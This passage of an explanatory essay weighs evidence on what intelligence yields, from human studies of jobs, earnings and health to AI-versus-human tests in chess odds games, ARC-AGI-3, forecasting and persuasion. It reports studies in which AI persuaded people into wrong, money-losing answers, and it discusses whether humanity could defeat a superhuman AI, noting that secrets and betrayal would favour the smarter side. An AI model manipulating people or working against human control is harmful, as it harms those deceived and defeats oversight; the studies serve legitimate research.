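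Other qualities were more closely related to c. Groups did better if their members were good at recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes (a correlation of 0.26), and worse if a few people dominated the conversation. Groups with more women also tended to do better, mostly because the women in the sample were better at recognising emotions.

These results don't show that intelligence is unimportant in groups. The first study had only 40 groups, so a correlation below about 0.31 would not have been significant even if it was real. Across both studies, average intelligence correlated with c at 0.15, somewhat weaker than the link between c and recognising emotions. Random groups of three also differ less in average intelligence than individuals do, which makes the effect of intelligence harder to detect.

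Later researchers challenged the findings more directly. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivam Gupta reported three studies with 312 people in which individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, while turn-taking and the number of women made no clear difference. The same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and doubted that there was a general factor of group performance. They argued that groups making little effort could have produced some of the correlations between tasks. In 2021 a team that included Woolley responded with an analysis of more than 5,000 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skills did.

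The disagreement bears on how much a group gains from recruiting cleverer people instead of organising the people it has. Bates and Gupta found that people with higher intelligence scores were also better at reading emotions from eyes, so some of what Woolley and colleagues attributed to social sensitivity may also be due to intelligence.

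## What higher test scores predict over people's lives

Long-term studies test people's intelligence when they are young and record what happens to them over the following decades. Later success cannot have caused the earlier score, but wealthy parents, good schools or a healthy childhood could have caused both. The recorded outcomes, such as salary or date of death, also rarely show which benefit of intelligence produced them.

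### Job performance

In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter summarised 85 years of research on how well employers can predict job performance. They reported a correlation of 0.51 between scores on general intelligence tests and job performance. At that correlation, an applicant in the top half for intelligence has about a 67% chance of being in the top half for performance.

The average correlation researchers actually observed was only about 0.28, and two corrections raise it to about 0.5. The first is for supervisors' ratings, which measure performance imprecisely and so hide part of its link with intelligence. If only 60% of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between workers, correcting for this raises the correlation to about 0.36. The second is for restricted range. Employers turn away many low scorers, so the people they hire differ less in intelligence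 than the applicants did, which lowers the observed correlation. If workers' scores are only two-thirds as spread out as applicants' scores, correcting for this raises 0.36 to about 0.5.

In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that earlier researchers had applied the second correction where it did not belong. In most of the studies, firms tested existing employees, whom they had hired by other means, such as interviews. If interview results have a correlation of 0.3 with intelligence, hiring the best 30% of interviewees reduces the spread of intelligence by only about 3%, which leaves almost nothing to correct. Their revised estimate was 0.31, lower than their estimate for structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions.

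Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran reject the much lower estimate in *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*. They defend correcting for restricted range in studies of existing employees. The range may be restricted because, for example, low scorers have already left or lost their jobs. Other critics object that the revision ignores job complexity, although intelligence seems to matter more in complex jobs. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) stood by their figures in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. Studies from this century point to an even lower correlation, of about 0.22.

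Even with a correlation of 0.22, an applicant in the top half for intelligence would have a 57% chance of being in the top half for performance, so the dispute is only about the size of the benefit. Settling it would not show what kind of benefit it is. Schmidt and Hunter's explanation was that more intelligent workers learn the job faster and end up knowing more about it. If they are right, the benefit is mostly efficiency and social learning.

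### Patents and publications within the top 1%

The best human evidence that creative output keeps rising with intelligence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971. It follows more than 5,000 Americans who scored in the top 1% of their age group before they were 13. They took the SAT, an exam for university applicants about four years older, because a test for their own age would have been too easy to show the differences between them.

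Four decades later, two of the study's groups had published 85 books and 7,572 refereed articles and secured 681 patents, according to *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015), a post on Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who wrote the post, had joined the study at age 11. These totals show that very able children often do well, but not whether the ablest of them do better than the others.

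To test whether greater intelligence still helps above an IQ of 120, researchers divided the top 1% into quarters by their maths scores at 13. Everyone in the bottom quarter was well above that level. Over the next ten years, the top quarter did better than the bottom quarter on more than 90% of 37 educational measures. It also went on to earn more doctorates and patents.

To test whether more education might explain the patents, Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow in 2008 grouped 1,586 participants by their highest degree. Within each group, from bachelor's degrees to doctorates, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication more than 25 years later.

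Medical Xpress (2016) describes 259 people from a separate talent search who had scored in the top 0.01%. By age 40, 37% had doctorates, whereas about a quarter of people in the top 1% and one or two in a hundred Americans overall earn one. Of the 259, 7.5% were tenured professors by that age and only 9% had at least one patent, so high intelligence isn't enough to make someone an inventor.

Parents who enter a child in a talent search probably also help in other ways, and participants who had more advanced science and maths teaching at school achieved more later. Finland's military test data largely avoid selection by parents because they cover about 80% of native-born men. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) cites a study by Philippe Aghion and colleagues that matched the scores to patent records. About 7% of men with the highest score on the visual puzzles became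 inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. Family background could still contribute to this difference.

A patent is good evidence of creative problem-solving, since the invention has to be new. A long list of articles is less clear evidence, because a fast worker can publish more papers without having better ideas. The precocious children were also selected mostly for mathematics, so the results may partly reflect mathematical talent rather than general intelligence.

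### Earnings

*Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* collects estimates of how much an extra IQ point adds to earnings, which range from about 1% to 2.4%. At 2% a point, someone with an IQ of 115 would earn about 35% more than someone with an IQ of 100. Education accounted for 41% to 72% of the gain in the studies that examined it. In *The Effect of Early Cognitive Ability on Earnings Over the Life-Cycle*, Falch and Sandgren Massih compared people's test scores at age 10 with their earnings up to age 65, and found that most of the return came through education.

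Education may be one of the ways intelligence improves people's outcomes, rather than a competing explanation for them. A bright child may learn more from the same teacher, which is a form of social learning. But employers may also pay for the diploma itself, in which case some of the gain comes from winning a place that another student would otherwise have had.

The size of the gain might also change at high levels of intelligence. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) tested this with four representative studies that followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain. People with higher scores in youth tended to do better on most measures of education, work, health and social life. Brown and colleagues found no level above which more intelligence stopped helping. Where the relationship seemed to bend, the bend either explained less than 1% of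 the differences between people or did not appear in the other studies. But a representative sample of that size would include only about 65 people with an IQ above 145, so these data provide little evidence about people in that range.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the military test scores of 59,000 Swedish men with their later wages. Average intelligence rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean (an IQ of 115). The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Intelligence also made no difference to prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament, according to Linköping University (2023). The University of Amsterdam (2023) reports that the researchers thought luck and social background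 probably mattered a great deal at the top.

Finnish and Norwegian data contradict the plateau. In Finland, Terviö found that men at the 80th percentile of earnings scored, on average, at about the 60th percentile on the military test, men at the 90th scored at the 68th, and men in the top 1% scored at the 80th. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reports that Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg then found a similar pattern in more than 350,000 men in each of the two countries. Part of the steep rise comes from measuring earnings in percentiles, because on a bell curve the middle of the top 1% is about three times as far from the 90th percentile as the 90th is from the 80th.

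Terviö could not explain why Sweden differed. Perhaps wealthy Swedish business owners took more of their income as capital gains, which wage data leave out, or future top earners tried less hard on the test. The finance industry might also have contributed, since Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, found that pay in Swedish finance rose sharply without any rise in the measured talent of its workers.

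The studies agree more about how intelligent top earners are than about the shape of the curve. Top earners are clever, but few are exceptionally intelligent. In Finland and Norway, the top 1% of earners scored on average one standard deviation above the median earner, close to the level of the Swedish plateau.

### Chief executives and the several-traits effect

Swedish chief executives show the same pattern. In *Are CEOs born leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer used military records of 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom later ran companies. At age 18 the men had taken an intelligence test and talked to a psychologist, who rated qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. The median head of a large company had scored higher than 83% of men on the intelligence test and 92% on the psychologist's rating, and was taller than 74%. On a combination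 of all three, weighted by how well each predicted becoming a chief executive, he ranked above 95%.

Intelligence beyond the 83rd percentile may still contribute to success. If success depends on several traits and some luck, the most successful people will usually be good at several things rather than the best at any one of them. Very high scorers are rare, and most of them lack one of the other requirements.

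To estimate the size of this effect, suppose intelligence and income each follow a bell curve, their correlation is 0.3, and every IQ point raises expected income by the same amount. People at a given income would then be, on average, 0.3 times as far above the mean in intelligence as in income, measured in standard deviations. The median head of a large Swedish company earned more than 99.9% of the population, which is 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. His expected intelligence would be 0.93 standard deviations above the mean, or higher than about 82% of men. Adams and colleagues found almost exactly this, even though the example assumes that more intelligence raises expected income at every level.

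The several-traits effect can therefore explain why successful people have only moderately high scores, but not, by itself, the Swedish plateau, because in the same calculation average intelligence keeps rising all the way to the top. Something else would have to change among the highest earners, such as luck or family connections becoming more important.

Chief executives with higher scores tended to run larger companies and earn more. The relationship was nearly linear, but the differences were modest. Heads of large companies earned about 12 times as much as other men, and Adams and colleagues could attribute only about a tenth of that premium to the three traits. Male managers who had better combinations of traits but never ran a large company outnumbered the heads of large companies by more than 100 to one. High pay at the top seems to come mainly with the position, which fits the earlier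 distinction between intelligence and power.

### Leaders who seem too clever

In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) found signs that very high intelligence can even be a disadvantage. They gave an intelligence test to 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies. Subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated how well each manager inspired people, set strategy and helped others do their work. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell. Above 128, higher intelligence had a statistically significant association with lower ratings, according to the British Psychological Society.

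Dean Simonton had predicted such a peak in 1985. He assumed that people will follow a leader more intelligent than they are only if the gap is small enough for them to understand her, and that people more intelligent than the leader may challenge her. Suppose a leader's IQ is 18 points above her group's average. About 31% of the group are less intelligent than she is but within 15 points of her, and 12% are more intelligent, so her potential followers outnumber her potential critics by 19 percentage points, which is about the maximum. If she is 30 points above the average, she has hardly any critics, but only 14% of the group are close enough to follow her, and the difference shrinks to 11 percentage points. Antonakis and colleagues assumed that the managers' subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, so they expected the ratings to peak at 124, close to the peak they found.

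The study measured how leaders seem to others rather than what they achieve. Antonakis and colleagues mention research in which more brilliant American presidents performed better in office but had won election by narrower margins. Antonakis expects very intelligent leaders to have less trouble in strategic roles, where people judge them on results, according to the University of Lausanne.

The way companies choose managers could also make intelligence look like a disadvantage when it isn't. Suppose a firm promotes people whose intelligence and charm, each scored in points above average, add up to at least 40. Someone with 40 points for intelligence needs only average charm, while someone with 10 needs 30 points for charm. Among the managers, the more intelligent will tend to be less charming, even if the two traits are unrelated in everyone else. This could lower the ratings of the cleverest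 managers, but it doesn't explain the peak well, since it should hold ratings down across the whole range of intelligence. If the peak is real, the social benefit of intelligence depends partly on how far someone is ahead of other people, and a larger lead is not always better.

### Longer lives, but little extra happiness

On 1 June 1932, almost every 11-year-old at school in Scotland took the same intelligence test. Decades later, Lawrence Whalley and Ian Deary traced most of those who had taken it in Aberdeen. Children who had scored 15 points lower than others were 79% as likely to be alive at 76. Scotland tested another year group in 1947, and in 2017 Catherine Calvin, Deary and colleagues reported on 65,765 of those children. For each standard deviation higher that children scored, their risk of dying by age 79 was about 25% lower for heart disease and 28% lower for respiratory disease.

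Better judgement is one likely reason. The Scots born in 1921 grew up before people knew how dangerous smoking was, and those with higher scores were about as likely to start as anyone else. But once the dangers were known, they were more likely to quit. Every smoker had the option of quitting, so the higher scorers did better by making a better choice rather than by inventing a new option.

Intelligence might also predict a long life without causing it. A child's test score at 11 may partly reflect how healthy their brain and body already are, which would also explain why slow reactions predict an earlier death. Education and income may also link intelligence to longevity. In *Working memory, intelligence, and life success*, Mashburn, Burgoyne and Engle (2023) include physical health and mortality, along with achievement at school and work, among the outcomes that mental ability helps to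 predict.

*Cognitive Ability in Late Adolescence and Disability Pension in Middle Age*, another study, covering nearly all the Swedish men called up for military service in 1969–70, shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Across the whole range of scores, men with lower scores were more likely to receive a disability pension between the ages of about 40 and 59. The link shrank by 58% after the researchers adjusted for childhood circumstances, personality, health, education and later social position. Some of that reduction comes from removing the effect of other causes, such as a poor childhood. But if intelligence helps people get an education and then a safer job, adjusting for education and social position also removes part of its real benefit.

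People with higher scores are only slightly more satisfied with their lives. In 2012 Ruut Veenhoven and Yowon Choi reviewed 23 studies and found almost no correlation between individuals' intelligence and their happiness. Perhaps people get used to a higher income, or compare themselves with colleagues who are just as successful. People can therefore gain efficiency, creative success and income without feeling much better off. Intelligence still has benefits, since a longer life is valuable even if each year is no happier.

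### Jones's case that groups gain more

Veenhoven and Choi found a much stronger link with happiness when they compared the average scores of whole countries. Income follows a similar pattern, as described earlier. In *Hive Mind* (2015), Garett Jones estimates that one extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages for an individual, but that a country whose average is one point higher has about 6% higher income per person. If both figures reflect cause and effect, most of the benefit of a person's intelligence goes to other people.

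Jones suggests several ways this could happen. More intelligent people tend to save more, which gives everyone more machines and buildings to work with. They cooperate more in repeated games, as in the prisoner's dilemma experiments, and they may vote for better policies. They also make fewer mistakes in work that depends on many people. Suppose a product has ten parts, each made by a different worker, and one bad part ruins it. If each worker gets the part right 90% of the time, 35% of the products work, but this rises to 60% if each gets it right 95% of the time. Making each worker about 6% more reliable therefore raises the team's output by more than 70%.

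Most of these gains are neither efficiency nor creative problem-solving. Saving more is a matter of judgement, cooperation is a social benefit, and making fewer mistakes could count as either efficiency or judgement. Invention may also benefit many people, since one person can create a vaccine that protects millions, but Jones's argument does not depend on invention.

The national data are much weaker than the argument. Many of the figures come from collections that the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen began publishing in 2002. Some countries' averages rest on small or unrepresentative samples, and for countries without data, Lynn and Vanhanen used neighbouring countries' scores. In 2010 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues re-examined the African studies and found a considerably higher average than Lynn had reported, partly because he had left out many samples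 with higher scores. The anthropologist Rebecca Sear argued in 2022 that the figures are too inaccurate and biased for comparing countries at all. A test may also measure something different among people with little schooling or no experience of such puzzles.

Jones can reply that scores on international school tests, which use better samples, also correlate with national income. But those scores depend even more directly on the quality of schools, which richer countries can afford to improve. Average intelligence scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, too fast for genetic change, so living conditions must affect them. Jones's mechanisms are plausible, and experiments support some of them, but the sixfold difference between individuals and countries is not a reliable measure of how much a group gains.

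### Beyond the human range

All these studies compare people with one another, and people differ little compared with the possible range of minds. An IQ score shows how a person ranks among others of the same age, not how much intelligence they have, so an IQ of 150 does not mean 50% more intelligence than an IQ of 100. On a perfect bell curve, the highest scorer among eight billion people would score about 195, and IQ can't meaningfully measure a mind far more capable than that.

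Even if it did, human data could not show how the benefits continue beyond the human range. Suppose that in one world each standard deviation of intelligence adds one unit of benefit without limit, while in another the benefits level off at 20 units along a standard exponential curve. A person three standard deviations above average would gain 3 units in the first world and about 2.8 in the second, a difference that studies as imprecise as these could hardly detect. At 30 standard deviations, the gains would be 30 units and about 15.5.

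Intelligence also predicts less when the range of scores is restricted, as it is among a firm's employees if the firm has already turned away low scorers. Humanity as a whole is a narrow group too, because people have brains of much the same size and design and only one lifetime in which to learn. A weak correlation among them could therefore hide a large benefit from a much bigger difference in intelligence. But the steady rise in patents within the top 1% doesn't guarantee further gains, because some of it may come from competition. A patent goes to one inventor or team even if several were close to the same idea, so a small lead over rivals can be worth a great deal to the winner while bringing the invention forward by only a few months.

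## Controlled tests of AI against people

Machines are already far better than people at some tasks, so experiments that compare the two can show which benefits of intelligence keep growing beyond the human level. Chess is the clearest case, because computers have beaten the best players since Deep Blue's win over Kasparov.

### Why win rates stop rising

Every serious chess player has an Elo rating, a number that goes up with wins and down with losses. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

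E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, so equal players each expect 0.5. The formula gives a player with a 400-point lead an expected score of 1/1.1, or 0.91, and a player with an 800-point lead 1/1.01, or 0.99. The first 400 points add 0.41, the next 400 add 0.08, and 400 more add less than 0.01.

Win rates level off as a player's rating lead grows because nobody can win more than every game. This looks like diminishing returns to skill. Over 100 games, a player with an 800-point Elo lead has an expected score of 99, and one with a 2,000-point lead has an expected score of 99.999. Win rates therefore barely distinguish the two players, even if their skill differs greatly.

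A handicap avoids this ceiling. In games "at odds", the stronger side starts without one of its pieces. The handicap at which the two sides score equally measures how much material the stronger side's skill can replace. Players conventionally value a pawn at 1 point, a knight or bishop at 3, a rook at 5 and a queen at 9.

### An amateur with an extra queen

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a 2023 post by the blogger titotal, reports handicap games against Stockfish 14, one of the strongest chess programs. titotal was rated about 1100 and Stockfish about 3550, so the rating formula gave titotal roughly one chance in 1.3 million in a normal game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it started without its two bishops, each side won two games. When it was missing only a rook, titotal needed about 50 games to win one.

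The winning method was to avoid blunders and trade pieces whenever possible. With an extra queen, titotal began with 39 points of material against 30, a 30% advantage. After both sides had lost all their knights and bishops, the count was 27 to 18, a 50% advantage, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook was much less useful because it starts in a corner and usually comes into play late. By then, Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

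titotal was responding to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. The amateur can win with an extra queen, titotal argued, so people might defeat a more intelligent AI if they had far more resources.

But Stockfish isn't designed to play with a handicap. It chooses moves as if its opponent will always find the best reply. Against such an opponent, a side without its queen loses whatever it does, so the program looks for the move that delays defeat the longest, even if another move would be far more likely to confuse a human.

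### Leela's games against grandmasters

Volunteers working on another program, Leela Chess Zero, have built versions for odds games. Mcgowan's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* describes generating more than 400,000 training games in which a Leela network starts a piece down against a network that plays like a human. The two never switch sides, so Leela learns how to play from behind and how people tend to respond.

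*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the approach using rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time can't be exploited, but doesn't exploit an opponent's habits either. Against an opponent who plays rock half the time and the other two options a quarter of the time each, a random player breaks even, while someone who always plays paper wins 50% of rounds and loses only 25%. Always playing paper would lose badly to an opponent who noticed it. Leela's odds versions similarly play moves that a perfect opponent would punish but a person probably won't.

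More calculation can make Leela play worse when it starts a chess game without one of its pieces. Kaufman (2025) explains in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that with a deeper search, the program rates every move as losing and starts playing to lose slowly, as Stockfish does. Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the odds versions, therefore limited Leela to 20,000 positions per move, or about a second of search, when it started without a knight, and to only 800 when it started without its queen.

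The table shows results from several matches. In blitz, each player has about three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move.

| Date | Human side | Leela's missing piece | Human's time | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Mostly blitz | 3–7 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 3.5–4.5 |
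| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | Blitz | 8.5–0.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 strong players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 22–9 |

All five named players are grandmasters, and Caruana and Nakamura were among the best in the world. Kaufman (2025) reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura was surprised to lose the rook match, especially by such a wide margin. Nakamura had the first move in eight of the 14 games, which slightly increased Leela's handicap.

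The first two matches give a rough idea of how much Leela gained from learning how people play. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Navara faced a regular network, while Liang, whose rating was almost the same, faced one trained for odds. Leela scored 30% against Navara and 68% against Liang. By the rating formula, Leela played about 150 points below its opponent in the first match and about 130 above in the second, a gain of nearly 280 points. The matches had only 24 games in total, so the true figure could be quite different.

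Leela's improvement probably combines better judgement in chess with a social benefit, the ability to anticipate a particular kind of opponent's mistakes. Kaufman points out that avoiding even trades is good strategy for the weaker side against any opponent, since being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4.

Speed was also a large part of Leela's advantage. Against grandmasters in the world's top 50, Leela without a rook performed in blitz like a player rated 2909, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). In Jerusalem, where people had 90 minutes, it performed like one rated 2321. (It scored 71% against players with an average rating of 2166, which corresponds to a lead of 155 points.) Giving people more time to think, while Leela still moved at blitz speed, therefore lowered its performance rating by about 600 points. Benjamin also narrowly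 won his match at the slower pace, with two wins, one loss and five draws, according to the result Blass (2025) quotes in the same discussion as Kaufman.

These results undermine titotal's estimate of how much an extra queen is worth. Leela Chess Zero reports that in blitz a person needs to be close to international master strength, the level below grandmaster, to break even against Leela without its queen. titotal's rating was far below that. But the broader point still holds, since any player will lose with a large enough handicap. In early 2026 Leela played without its queen against opponents without a knight, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to score more than half over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won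 20–14.

In chess, greater skill can keep making up for missing pieces well after win rates have stopped rising, and a test against one program can badly underestimate how large a handicap skill can overcome. Chess results cannot establish how much intelligence would make up for a given lack of resources in the real world. titotal acknowledges that secrets, new technology and betrayal would help the more intelligent side outside chess, while the initial gap in resources could also be much larger than the loss of a queen.

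### Fewer actions in unfamiliar games

Chess programs practise one game enormously, so their skill is weak evidence of how efficiently a machine learns something new. Chollet, who defines intelligence by that efficiency, co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to build tests of it. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents 135 computer games played on a grid of coloured cells. Players get no instructions and have to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning.

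For each level, the scorers divide the number of actions a typical person needed to complete it by the number the AI needed, then square the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI gets 25%, and if it needed 100, it gets 1%. An AI that eventually succeeds by trying everything therefore scores close to zero. The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level the first time they saw the game. Later levels count for more, and the scorers limit the extra credit for beating the human figure, so the total cannot exceed 100%.

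When the test appeared in March 2026, no leading AI model scored above 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model scored 62.7% or 99.9% in September, depending on the harness, which is the software that connects the model to the game. The standard harness works with any company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

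The difference came mainly from memory rather than more reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% using the second harness. Games solved with both harnesses took about half as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) with the second. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, benefited in the same way.

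Comparisons between models are therefore fair only when they use the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score. Scores from the first weeks also need care because, according to *Workspace Optimization* (2026), the organisers changed the human baseline in April from the second-best person to the median and republished 15 of the games. These changes are far too small to explain a rise from below 1%.

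With the second harness at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. This is clear evidence that Astra is more efficient than the typical person, at least in trial and error. It was compared with ordinary members of the public, so the result does not show that Astra beats people who are unusually good at such games.

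AI models that understood a game's rules mostly played it in about as many actions as people did, although ARC Prize had expected them to need many more even on games they could solve. Models that didn't understand the rules made no progress, so low scores came largely from failing to discover the rules and the goal, which is closer to a failure of creative problem-solving than of efficiency. The efficiency that mostly followed discovery resembles that of Dennett's Popperian creatures, which test actions mentally before trying them.

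Astra cost much more than people did. Its run on 55 games, which scored 99.9%, cost $18,817 in computing, or about $340 a game, while the human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a person's brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. A machine can use one resource more efficiently than people and another far less efficiently. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that a nearly perfect score amounts to human-level general intelligence.

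### New ideas and ideas that work

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto tested machine creativity in 2024. They asked 49 researchers in language technology to each write a research proposal on one of seven topics. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, wrote proposals on the same topics. The experimenters put all the proposals into a similar style, and 79 researchers rated them without knowing whether a person or the AI system had written each one.

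On a scale of 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. They rated the AI's ideas slightly lower for feasibility, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the human writers thought of their idea on the spot, so a researcher's best idea of the year might have done better.

An idea may be untried, and so seem original, because it doesn't work. In a 2025 follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang therefore had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from the first study. Each spent more than 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed blind. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and overall quality. The AI's original lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

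The second study tests creative problem-solving better, because the first measured only whether ideas looked new and promising. But both used a model from 2024, and AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems, where a correct check rules out wrong ideas.

In a study published in January 2026, Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared language models with 100,000 people on a test of divergent thinking. Participants name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible, and a computer measures how far apart the words are in meaning. The best models scored higher than the average person. But the more creative half of the people scored higher, on average, than every model, and the top tenth were further ahead. The models tested were already well behind the newest ones when the study appeared, so its ranking may not hold for current systems.

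A more persistent weakness is that AI ideas tend to resemble each other. In their first study, Si and colleagues had the system generate 4,000 short ideas on each topic and found that only about 200 were not duplicates. Generating more ideas after the first few hundred added very few new ones. Different models also give similar answers. In a 2025 study, Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver.

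Niklas Holzner, Sebastian Maier and Stefan Feuerriegel combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants in a 2025 meta-analysis. They found no clear difference in creativity between AI and people working alone. People who used AI did somewhat better than people who didn't, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but their ideas were much less varied, by almost 0.9 standard deviations. So if a hundred companies ask similar models for a product idea, each may get a better idea than its staff would have had, but many of those ideas will be the same.

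### Forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that chess is a misleading guide to most other tasks. People play chess far below the best possible level, so a machine can play much better. They think people already perform close to the limit in many other tasks, because much of the remaining error comes from chance.

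Even flawless judgement may improve an election forecast's score only slightly. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower scores are better. If all the available evidence, weighed perfectly, gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21 on such questions, while one who says 60% will average 0.22.

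Narayanan and Kapoor made this testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. If they are right, judgement and social benefit, which are two alternatives to efficiency and creative problem-solving as the main gains from intelligence, would grow little beyond the human level in these areas.

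Results soon cast doubt on the forecasting half of the prediction. The website Metaculus runs a regular contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems forecast the same questions about politics, the economy and other news. A system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth out of more than 500 entrants in the summer 2025 Cup, and an AI system won in 2026.

A win shows that AI can compete with the best individual forecasters, but it does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor. Finishing first doesn't show how large the lead was, and with hundreds of entrants, every victory involves some luck. The contest also rewards forecasters for being right throughout the time a question is open. A program can check the news and revise every forecast each day, which few people have time to do, so part of its lead may come from efficiency rather than better judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction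 was also about trained people working in teams, whose combined forecasts are usually better than those of most members. A fair test would give such a team and an AI the same questions and tools over several years. Still, the idea that skilled people would stay ahead of AI no longer looks tenable.

Persuasion presents a stronger challenge. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. In a separate comparison involving real money, it was nearly three times as effective at raising donations as professional canvassers. The paper is a preprint and had not yet been peer reviewed, but these experts are much harder to beat than the untrained volunteers in many earlier experiments.

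A threefold advantage over professionals is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are already near the limit of persuasion in general. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was narrower. In 2025 they had already discussed experiments in which an AI persuaded people to give money to charity, and objected that people often do this voluntarily, so it doesn't show that an AI could talk someone into doing something harmful to themselves. Many donors are glad they gave, even though it leaves them with less money.

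One earlier experiment came closer to testing whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. In 2025 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had people take an online quiz with a bonus for correct answers, while a persuader tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than human persuaders who were paid for success, and when it argued for wrong answers, participants earned less. But they lost money because they believed something false, not because they knowingly acted against their interests, and the human persuaders were not professionals. The result therefore does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about serious personal sacrifices, and testing that prediction would be unethical in most cases.

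It is also unclear how much of AI's persuasive advantage comes from understanding people. In a study of nearly 77,000 people published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with factual claims, and that methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Adapting arguments to the individual helped much less. A model can produce dozens of relevant claims in the time a canvasser needs for two or three, so its persuasive advantage may come largely from speed and broad knowledge. Limiting AI and human persuaders to the same number of claims would show how much of the advantage remains.

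## What more capable AI has produced in use

The record of AI in use in 2025 and 2026 is harder to interpret than the result of a chess match. Companies rarely run the same project both with and without AI. They also pick the jobs, decide how much to spend, and mostly publish their successes. But the record can show whether better performance on a task produced something people wanted, which most controlled tests don't measure.

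### Half a million lines in 11 days

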